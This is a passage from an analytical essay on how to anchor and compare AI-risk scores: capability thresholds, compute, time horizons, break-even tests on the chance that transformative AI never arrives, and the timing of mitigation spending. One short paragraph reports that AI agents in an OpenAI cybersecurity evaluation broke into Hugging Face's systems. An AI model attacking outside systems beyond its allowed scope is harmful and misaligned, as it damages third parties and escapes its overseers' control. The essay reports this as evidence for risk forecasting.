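| Sixfold | about 8 × 10^24 |

If the compute needed for the capability fell sixfold a year, it would end up below the EU's threshold. A scheme that used 10^28 to mark the start of a dangerous stage would then mark it far too late, because models with much less compute would already have the dangerous capability.

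Published estimates of the improvement range from about threefold to about sixfold a year. Anthropic's policy uses threefold in a worked example. The compute needed at the low and high rates differs by a factor of two after one year and by a factor of 16 after four years.

The scorer could try to correct for this by writing "10^28 operations at 2026 efficiency". That fixes the meaning but loses the main advantage of compute, which is that people can simply count it. In 2030, someone would have to estimate four years of efficiency gains to decide whether a model had passed the threshold.

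The newest model doesn't always use the most training compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than the earlier GPT-4.5. If progress were measured by training compute, AI would seem to have gone backwards between the two.

The experts in the survey by Schuett and colleagues were neutral on whether some thresholds should use training compute at all (0.28). They agreed that nobody should rely on compute alone to decide that a system is unacceptably risky (1.20). They were more favourable to using it to select systems for closer examination (0.68), which is probably also its best role in a scoring scheme. When a model passes a compute threshold, the organisers can check whether any capability threshold has been crossed, but passing the compute threshold would not by itself change a score.

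### Measured progress as a scale

Raters could score a risk at several levels of a continuous measure of AI progress, rather than only before and after a threshold. These levels would replace dates such as 2030, 2040 and 2050. Raters who expect fast progress could then use the same form as those who expect slow progress, and separately give the dates when they expect AI to reach each level.

METR's time horizon is the best-known candidate. It is the length of task that an AI model can complete with a given chance of success, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person takes. Forecasters could estimate the yearly risk when the horizon is one hour, one working day, one week and one month. If progress stopped at one week, the first three scores would remain usable and the one-month score would never apply.

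METR can't yet reliably measure the higher levels, such as a working week of 40 hours. It warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Exponential growth would take the horizon through those levels quickly. If it doubled every four months, for example, it would rise from 16 hours to a working month of about 167 hours in just over a year. A scheme that needs those levels would have to wait for longer tasks or use a different measure.

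A long horizon is also more relevant to some risks than to others. AI that can work alone on software for a week may be better at hacking or at evading its developers. But its horizon on software tasks is much weaker evidence of whether it can help someone grow a virus, so biological risk would still need its own threshold.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score, which avoids the limits of any single test. It works well for comparing general progress, but two models with nearly the same score can pose different risks. thezvi reports that Anthropic's own version of the index gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 162.1, slightly above Claude Fable 5's 161, and takes this as evidence that Opus 5 performs about as well overall as Anthropic's strongest models. Yet Opus 5 could not link many software flaws into one attack the way Claude Mythos 5 could, partly because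 Anthropic had avoided training it on such tasks. In virology, Opus 5 looked marginally better than Mythos 5. A scheme that gave Opus 5 and Mythos 5 the same cyber risk because they perform similarly overall would be wrong.

New tests can also change the scores of old models, so a scorer should note which edition of the index an entry refers to.

AI can reach Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research either by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or by contributing to a doubling of the rate of progress. In the policy's example, compute and efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, for a combined gain of 9×. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' progress, or 9 × 9 = 81×. Doubling the rate of progress is a much higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the effort doesn't necessarily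 bring twice the progress.

A speed threshold like this comes closer to TAI than most ability thresholds, because faster research could make every other dangerous ability arrive sooner. But it requires knowing how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe once AI is doing much of the work. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 had not produced a sustained doubling attributable to AI. Outsiders would have trouble checking this judgment because it relies on internal measures.

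### Forecasting anchors are not risk anchors

The AI Futures Project uses the time horizon, coding uplift and revenue to forecast when powerful AI will arrive. Each can be extrapolated to a level at which the forecaster expects a milestone such as the Automated Coder.

These measures were chosen to predict dates, not to mark where a risk changes. Revenue may be a good guide to how useful customers find AI, but a company can double its revenue by selling the same model to twice as many people, or lose half of it in a price war, without making it any easier to design a virus. More customers could increase the risk of fraud, so even the direction of the link between revenue and risk depends on which risk is being scored.

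Coding uplift is more clearly connected to danger because it affects how fast AI improves. A scorer could ask for the risk at a given uplift without settling whether the Automated Coder arrives at that level. The main obstacle is measuring uplift, because only the companies can see how fast their programmers would work without AI, and fewer and fewer of those programmers will work without it.

To use any of these measures in a risk score, the rater has to explain what becomes more dangerous at a given level of the measure and why, because the forecasting model doesn't cover this. Without that explanation, the measure can still help estimate when a capability threshold will be reached, but it shouldn't replace the threshold.

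### Waiting for effects in the world

Growth, employment and recorded incidents are closer to what most people mean by transformation. Five participants in a public consultation that accompanied Schuett and colleagues' survey suggested thresholds based on economic impact, such as the value that automated research adds.

These effects come late. If the anchor is a year in which world output grows by more than 15%, statisticians can confirm it only after the year ends, and AI may have been dangerous for a long time by then. It is also hard to tell whether AI or an ordinary recession caused a rise in unemployment, so an employment anchor should specify how much of the change must be due to AI and who will decide.

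For cyberattacks, recorded incidents can be more timely. Caputo and colleagues expect AI to cause minor harm before major harm, because poorly protected systems are easier to attack. Existing reporting would capture many of the early attacks, which they call "practical evaluations" of the technology. There may be no such warning for biological risk if the first successful attack is catastrophic.

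During a cybersecurity evaluation in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not yet placed any model at the Critical threshold, and Astra was not involved. A scheme that used Critical to mark when AI starts attacking outsiders on its own would have dated that danger too late, whereas one anchored to incidents would have recorded it.

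An incident can't be the anchor for its own risk, for the same reason that a catastrophe shouldn't count as the arrival of TAI. Smaller incidents can be anchors, as long as people report them consistently. Otherwise, a new reporting law could increase the number of reports and make it look as if a more dangerous stage had begun.

### Comparing the anchors

The ratings below are judgments based on the evidence above, for a scheme that covers several kinds of risk.

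| Anchor | Observable? | Tracks the risk? | Fixed in meaning? | Works if TAI never comes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Usually, but hard to rule out and hard for outsiders to check | Well for the named risk, apart from safeguards and defences | If the wording and baseline are frozen | Yes, once AI reaches it |
| Training compute | Yes, if developers disclose it | Poorly | No, it drifts with efficiency | Yes |
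| Time horizon | Up to about 16 hours with METR's current tasks | Partly, for hacking and independent action | If the tasks and success rate are fixed | Yes, at the levels reached |
| Capabilities index | Yes | Poorly for any single risk | Within one edition | Yes, at the levels reached |
| Coding uplift | Mostly inside companies | For risks from faster AI research | Only with a fixed baseline | Yes, at the levels reached |
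| Revenue | Yes, if companies publish it | Poorly | No, prices and markets change | Yes |
| Growth and employment | Yes, but late | For economic risks | If the cause is specified | Yes, for smaller effects |
| Recorded incidents | Yes, if people report them | Closely, but sometimes too late | If reporting rules stay the same | Yes |

For most risks, a capability threshold is the best starting point, with compute or an index used to decide when to check it. Labour is an exception, because the share of work that AI does measures the harm more directly than any test of what it could do.

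### Translating a "Mid" entry

The Longterm Wiki's grid gives biological risk an illustrative 7 in the Mid stage, shortly before TAI. To turn this into a capability anchor, a scorer could go through four steps:

1. Ask why the risk is higher in Mid than in Near. Suppose the rater answers that AI will by then help amateurs to make known pathogens but won't yet be able to replace the best specialists.
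2. Find thresholds that match the answer. Here the stage runs from CB-1 to CB-2, as worded in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy. The first model from any developer counts, and a named panel decides when one qualifies.
3. Replace the 7 with a yearly risk. No formula can do this, because the 7 is only a rank. The rater enters 0.4% a year between the thresholds and 0.8% a year after CB-2, allowing for the safeguards and defences that the rater expects.
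4. Add an end date, so that the score exists even if no model ever reaches CB-2. The rater chooses the end of 2036.

The new entry reads "biological catastrophe, 0.4% a year from CB-1 until CB-2 or the end of 2036". All of these numbers are illustrative. For the ten years from the start of 2027, they give the following totals:

| AI reaches CB-2 | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|
| At the start of 2029 | 7.0% |
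| At the start of 2033 | 5.5% |
| Not before 2037 | 3.9% |

The first total is 1 − 0.996² × 0.992⁸, for two years at the lower rate and eight at the higher one. Raters who disagree about when AI will reach CB-2 can still agree on both yearly rates. The last row gives the score for a world in which AI stalls.

The new entry also puts 2028 in the same stage for every rater, regardless of when they expect TAI, because they only have to check whether a model has reached CB-2 by then.

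The translation depends on the rater's answer in the first step. If the rater had given biological risk a 7 because governments might start secret weapons programmes as they raced towards TAI, anchoring the score to the stage between CB-1 and CB-2 would leave out the reason for it. An observable sign of such a race would be a better anchor, or the entry could remain relative to TAI, with the probability that TAI does not arrive stated beside it.

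## Testing, updating and using the scores

A reader who disagrees with the no-arrival probability beside a score can substitute another and see whether the ranking of risks changes. This is a break-even test, which varies one input while holding the others fixed to find the value at which two risks swap places.

### Where the ranking reverses

In the example with TAI in 2035, in 2055 or not before 2100, the transition risk was 8% and the pandemic risk 2.8%. If n is the probability that TAI does not arrive before 2100, and the two dates remain equally likely, the transition risk is 10% × (1 − n). The pandemic risk is 1.8% × (1 − n) + 7.0% × n, because it averages 1.8% over the two futures with TAI and is 7.0% in the future without it.

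| No-arrival probability | Transition risk | Pandemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 8.0% | 2.8% |
| 40% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| 54% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 70% | 3.0% | 5.5% |

The two risks are equal at about 54%. For any transition risk and state risk, the break-even point is

n = (T − A) / (T − A + N)

where T is the transition risk if TAI arrives, A is the average state risk if it arrives, and N is the state risk if it doesn't. Here that is 8.2 / (8.2 + 7.0). If T is smaller than A, the state risk is larger at every value of n and no break-even point exists.

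The 2026 expert panel's 20% is well below the break-even point of 54%, and Davidson's 80% is well above it. The arrival dates matter much less. The break-even point would be 57% if every arrival came in 2035 and 51% if every arrival came in 2055.

The test is worth running on each rater as well as on the group, because a pooled probability can hide disagreement about which risk ranks first. Ana, Ben and Carla, the three invented raters from earlier, put the no-arrival probability at 5%, 20% and 70%. If all three accept the other numbers, Ana and Ben rank the transition first and Carla ranks pandemics first.

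### What happens to the old risks afterwards

The example assumes that TAI ends the danger from pandemics. The next table changes that assumption and repeats the test.

| Yearly pandemic risk after TAI | Pandemic risk if n is 20% | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2.8% | 54% |
| 0.05% (halved) | 5.0% | 44% |
| 0.1% (unchanged) | 7.0% | 30% |
| 0.2% (doubled) | 11.0% | None: pandemics always rank first |

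For a rater whose no-arrival probability is near 20%, the assumption about the years after TAI matters more than the no-arrival probability. Under the original assumption, the rater could change that probability to anything from 5% to 50% and the ranking would stay the same. But with the probability fixed at 20%, the ranking reverses if the yearly pandemic risk after TAI exceeds about 0.12%, which is only a quarter higher than it is now.

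Raters may disagree even more about the transition risk. At a no-arrival probability of 20%, lowering the transition risk from 10% to below 3.5% reverses the ranking. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration, the worried group's estimate was 20%, far above 3.5%, and the sceptical group's was 0.12%, far below it.

Changing one input at a time can mislead when the inputs are linked. For example, if a worldwide AI ban is likely, the no-arrival probability is higher, and the cooperation between governments needed for the ban could also lower the yearly pandemic risk.

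Few people have tested influential AI forecasts this way. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that outside researchers have not systematically reproduced the main forecasting models or checked how much the results depend on particular assumptions.

### If 2035 passes without TAI

Suppose 2035 begins and TAI has not arrived. The 40% probability of arrival on that date drops to zero. Rescaling the remaining 40% and 20% to total 100% raises the probability of arrival in 2055 to 67% and of no arrival to 33%.

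Over the remaining 65 years, the transition risk is 67% × 10%, or 6.7%. The pandemic risk is 67% × 2.0% + 33% × 6.3%, or about 3.4%. The pandemic score rose from 2.8%, even though the period is eight years shorter, because the scenario in which TAI ends the danger soonest is no longer possible. The transition is still the larger risk, but by a factor of 2.0 instead of 2.8.

With only two possible dates, the probabilities jump, and the no-arrival probability would reach 100% once 2055 passed without an arrival. A forecast that spreads arrival over many years changes more gradually. Even if nobody becomes more pessimistic about AI, the no-arrival probability in the rough distribution built from the 2026 panel's medians rises from 20% to 25% if AGI has not arrived by 2039, to 33% if it has not by 2050, and to 50% if it has not by 2065.

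A missed date also does not necessarily discredit the forecaster. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by Toby Ord, describes Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all mental work. The forecast's most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. If 2028 passes without such a system, each later possibility becomes about 1.37 times as likely (1/0.73), so one he put at 10% rises to about 14%.

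Ord fears that the public will be less forgiving. Most people treat a named year as a deadline, and many news outlets reported the *AI 2027* scenario, which Kokotajlo co-wrote, as a firm prediction rather than an illustration. Publishing a probability for each period gives readers less reason to make that mistake.

### Evidence other than the calendar

The calculation for 2035 used only the fact that TAI had not arrived. By then people will know much more. AI systems might be running most research laboratories, or they might have hardly improved since 2028, and the estimate should not be 33% in both cases.

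A rater can prepare for this by choosing a milestone short of TAI and estimating how likely it is in each branch. For example, a rater might think AI is 90% likely to complete month-long software projects on its own by 2035 if TAI is coming in 2055, and 30% likely if TAI isn't coming before 2100. If AI reaches the milestone, the weights become 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for arrival in 2055 and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 for no arrival, so the probability of no arrival is 0.06/0.42, or 14%. If AI misses the milestone, the weights are 0.04 and 0.14, and the probability of no arrival is 78%.

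| What the rater knows in 2035 | No-arrival probability | Transition risk | Pandemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that TAI has not arrived | 33% | 6.7% | 3.4% |
| AI has also reached the milestone | 14% | 8.6% | 2.6% |
| AI has also missed the milestone | 78% | 2.2% | 5.3% |

So the milestone can reverse the ranking, but the passing of 2035 alone does not. In the second row, the no-arrival probability is lower than the original 20%, even though TAI did not arrive by the first date.

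*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes two milestones that a scorer could use: AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Reaching either would be a reason to revise the assumptions behind long timelines. The RAND report also matches indicators to disputed questions. The share of AI research that AI performs bears on how fast progress could become, while national productivity statistics bear on how quickly the economy absorbs AI. Since TAI is a change in society, a scorer needs both kinds of indicator.

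RAND advises against tying automatic policy responses to such indicators. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People dispute the significance of a milestone when it happens, even if they agreed on it beforehand. Scorers have an easier task than governments because they can adjust a probability slightly without committing anyone to act. Writing down the 90% and the 30% in advance also makes it harder to explain the result away.

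A rater can easily count one piece of evidence three times by updating separately on longer software tasks, higher coding test scores and faster programmers, since all three may reflect the same advance. It is also easy to update only the date when the evidence may change the danger as well. If developers have found reliable ways to control strong AI systems by 2035, for example, the 10% for the transition should fall too.

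### From a score to a priority

A transition risk 2.8 times as large as the pandemic risk does not justify 2.8 times as much funding, because the funding should also depend on how much of each risk the money would remove. Suppose $10 million would remove one-hundredth of the pandemic risk but only one five-hundredth of the transition risk. It would then reduce the pandemic risk by 0.028 percentage points or the transition risk by 0.016 points, so it would be better spent on pandemics.

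*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says one reason officials make so little use of forecasts is that they can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a particular policy would change that chance. RAND recommends conditional questions instead, such as how a forecast changes under different investments or diplomatic agreements.

How much of a risk a project can reduce also depends on when TAI arrives. A project that starts in 2027 and needs ten years to have any effect would be too late for a transition in 2035. It can therefore influence only the 4 percentage points of transition risk that come from arrival in 2055, which is half of the total. It can still influence about two-thirds of the pandemic risk (1.9 of 2.8 points), mostly in the branch without TAI.

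The right kind of work can also depend on when a disaster would happen. *timing of existential risk mitigation* uses climate change as an example. If climate change does enormous damage within the next decade, the cause will probably be a feedback effect that nobody foresaw, rather than the slow build-up of industrial emissions. Preparing for the early disaster and preventing the late one require different work, and a single climate score would not help anyone choose between them.

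Scores should also reflect how long a benefit lasts. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model Thorstad used by allowing for more complex changes in risk over time and for benefits that last for different periods. The extended model can be used to test when reducing existential risk should be a global priority. A scoring scheme that stops at 2100 can leave out most of this, but it should still distinguish a vaccine stockpile that expires in ten years from a treaty that might hold for fifty.

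Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that, other things equal, people should prefer to work early and to work on risks that might come early. He reasons that nobody knows when each risk will arrive, that extra work brings diminishing returns, and that more people will probably work on these risks later.

A calculation shows how these reasons combine. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving early, when ten researchers will have worked on its risks, and a 60% chance of arriving late, when 100 will have. Suppose also that the value of adding a researcher is inversely proportional to that number. A researcher preparing for early arrival is then worth 0.2/10, or 0.02, and one preparing for late arrival is worth 0.6/100, or 0.006. The next researcher would therefore do more good preparing for early arrival, even though it is only a third as likely.

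On this basis, *Allocating risk mitigation across time* suggested in 2015, when the field was tiny and early arrival seemed unlikely, that people might be investing too little in scenarios where AI comes soon, because there would be no time to address them later. The reasoning still works, but the numbers have changed. If 60 researchers now prepare for early arrival and 100 will have prepared for late arrival, the late case is worth more with the same probabilities.

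Other work on timing also tends to favour acting early, with qualifications. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* concludes that funders should probably be spending more now. It names the FTX Foundation, which has since collapsed, as an important funder, so anyone who uses the conclusion should check it against current budgets. An essay by Ord for the Global Priorities Project finds that the best time to act depends on the type of work. People see distant problems less clearly, so some direct work is better left until the problem is clearer. Setting a field's direction, training its members and helping it grow are worth more at the start, because all later work benefits.

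### Planning for a wide range of dates

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that most people should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Informed experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and many have wide ranges themselves. His own median for TAI is 2038, with an 80% interval from three to a hundred years away.

Ord warns against two responses to this uncertainty. The first is to choose the most convenient date, as a minister might on hearing that experts disagree. Ord compares this to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also consider it credible that it won't erupt. The second is to wait for the uncertainty to clear up, which may not happen until the events themselves, when only crude responses will be left.

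Ord advises giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone justifies, since people will be least prepared for it, while continuing work that takes years to produce results. A book, for example, needs about five years to have much influence. Ord puts the chance of TAI within five years at about 1 in 5, so a book project keeps 80% of the value it would have if there were no deadline. A loss of that size is modest for founding an organisation or a research field, which can grow for decades. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

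The remaining half reflects how neglected AI safety is as well as the deadline. The field is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes immediate work more valuable. Forethought acknowledges in its essay that this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late.

One reader agreed that the range should be wide but still thought most people should focus on short timelines. This reader gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. The reader also thought early arrival would be more dangerous, and easier to plan for because less would have changed. Above all, the reader expected work aimed at short timelines to transfer fairly well to longer ones, and better than work aimed at long timelines would transfer to short ones.

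The strength of this reply depends on the probabilities. Suppose a quick project is worth 1 unit if TAI comes within five years and some fraction of a unit if it comes later, while a slow project is worth nothing within five years and 1.5 units after that. With Ord's 20% chance of early arrival, the slow project has an expected value of 1.2 units, and the quick one can't exceed 1 even if it keeps all of its value when TAI comes later. With the reader's 50% chance, the slow project's expected value is 0.75 units, and the quick one is better if it keeps more than half of its value. Ord and the reader had different milestones in mind, so some of the gap between their estimates may not be a real disagreement.

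Another reader doubted Ord's claim that people who work on AI risk already hedge well against early arrival. The reader objected that much of their research on problems other than alignment includes no explanation of how anyone would solve those problems if little time remained.

In a podcast interview with Wiblin (2026), recorded in July, Ord conceded that work for short timelines is more concrete and more neglected. He also considers governments' neglect of early arrival a bigger mistake than his colleagues' overconfidence about it. But he wants different people to specialise in different arrival dates. For example, the town below the volcano needs an evacuation plan in case it erupts within a year, and earthworks to divert the lava in case it takes ten years. This answers much of the dispute about transfer, since a community can do both kinds of work even when one person can't, though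 it still has to decide how much of each to do.

### Acting when the probabilities are disputed

The next table gives invented benefits for three actions, in percentage points of catastrophic risk removed. The last three columns weight those benefits by different probabilities of arrival in 2035, in 2055 or never.

| Action | TAI in 2035 | TAI in 2055 | No TAI before 2100 | At 40/40/20 | At 70/10/20 | At 20/20/60 |
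|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for current AI systems | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Fifteen-year research programme | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Pathogen monitoring | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

Expected value, the weighted average in the last three columns, selects a different action for each set of probabilities. It uses all the available information, but people who dispute the probabilities will also dispute the choice. A cautious rule that maximises the benefit in the worst branch always selects pathogen monitoring. This rule doesn't use probabilities, so it would select monitoring even if the chance of no arrival were 1%, when the research programme might do far more good.

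Some safeguards reduce the need to know when transformative AI will arrive. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's "anytime" approach, which favours measures that a developer could quickly add to its existing development process, such as monitoring a model's outputs and restricting what it can access. Shah and colleagues consider it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they leave aside foundational research that might take many years, even though such research could bring greater benefits.

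If AI progress stalls, they expect the approach to fail "relatively gracefully", because it would be less useful but much of the danger it addresses would also disappear. It would do worse if a new way of building AI replaced the current one, since many of the measures would no longer fit. The approach also assumes that abilities will not jump suddenly, since a jump would leave no time to deal with the dangers it postpones, including new risks from superintelligence. It therefore protects against uncertainty about the date better than against uncertainty about the technology. In the table, safeguards of this kind bring no benefit if TAI never comes, although they may also cost little.

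Officials can also look for measures that are useful in every scenario. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists technical expertise in government, the capacity to evaluate AI systems, ways to track their abilities, and forums for international coordination. It separates these from policies that make sense only on certain timelines, such as strict near-term safety requirements if powerful AI is close, or waiting to see how jobs change if it isn't.

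RAND gives arguments for and against leaning towards early dates. If TAI comes in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the harm could be severe and obvious, whereas expertise built too early would still be useful. But excessive precaution does harm that is harder to see, such as rules that only large companies can afford to follow and inventions that nobody pursues. The argument from catastrophe, taken far enough, would justify almost any spending on safety.

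RAND compromises by matching the timing of each policy to its subject. Security measures should respond to what an AI can demonstrably do, before it is released. Support for workers can respond to actual job losses, but governments need years to set up the programmes that would deliver it. This is sensible, though "every scenario" overstates the range RAND covers. RAND mentions that AI progress could stagnate for a long time but does not develop that scenario, so a measure can pass its test without being of much use if transformative AI never arrives.

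Scenario planning can include that branch explicitly. Convergence Analysis uses a grid with columns for business as usual, AGI in about 20 years and AGI in about five, and rows for whether making AI safe is easy, moderately hard or very hard. A planner checks a strategy against all nine combinations, which can reveal effects that separate lists would miss. For example, if safety is easy, early AGI might be better than late AGI, even for someone who would otherwise prefer more time.

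The method gets harder with every feature a planner adds. Kilian and colleagues, whose work Convergence Analysis reviews, listed 14 features with 47 possible values in total, which combine into more than 15 million scenarios. They used expert forecasts to reduce these to four, so their results are only as reliable as the forecasts. Convergence Analysis also accepts that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, so planners have to judge which scenarios are more likely.

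None of these methods removes the need for probabilities, but a funder may not need precise ones. A reasonable procedure, assembled here from the methods above, is to estimate each action's benefit in every branch and drop any action that another beats in all of them. The funder then finds the probabilities at which the best remaining action changes. With the invented numbers, and with 2035 and 2055 equally likely, the research programme is best if the no-arrival probability is below about 53%, and pathogen monitoring is best above that. Funders who disagree about whether it is 10% or 40% don't need to settle the question, because the research programme is best either way. If their estimates lie on both sides of 53%, splitting the money is a sensible hedge, especially if the first part of each budget does the most good.

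### A checklist for published scores

The right-hand column lists signs that a reader can spot without access to the raters or their spreadsheets.

| Question to ask | Sign that the author neglected it |
|---|---|
| Does the author define the anchor and give an end date? | A column says "before TAI" and nothing more. |
| Does the author give a no-arrival probability? | The forecast is a single year, or the date ranges add up to 100% with no row for later or never. |
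| Does every risk have a value for futures without TAI? | Cells are blank, or every figure is conditional on arrival. |
| Does the author separate state risks from transition risks? | One formula converts all the risks to a longer period. |
| Does the author explain what TAI does to existing risks? | The pandemic risk stops, or carries on unchanged, on the day TAI arrives, with no reason given. |
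| Do the units allow arithmetic? | The author averages ranks from 1 to 10. |
| Did each rater give dates and conditional risks together? | Only group medians appear, and multiplying them does not give the published total. |
| If there are several transformations, did raters estimate the wait between them? | The author subtracts one survey median from another. |
| Will the anchor mean the same thing in ten years? | The score cites a company's threshold without its wording or version, or an amount of compute without a year. |
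| Does the author say what would reverse the ranking? | The ranking comes with no break-even value and no alternative assumptions. |
| Does the author explain how to update the score? | A forecast date has passed and the other probabilities have not changed, or they have changed only because time passed. |
| Does the author keep risk separate from priority? | The recommended budget is proportional to the scores, with no estimate of what the money would change. |
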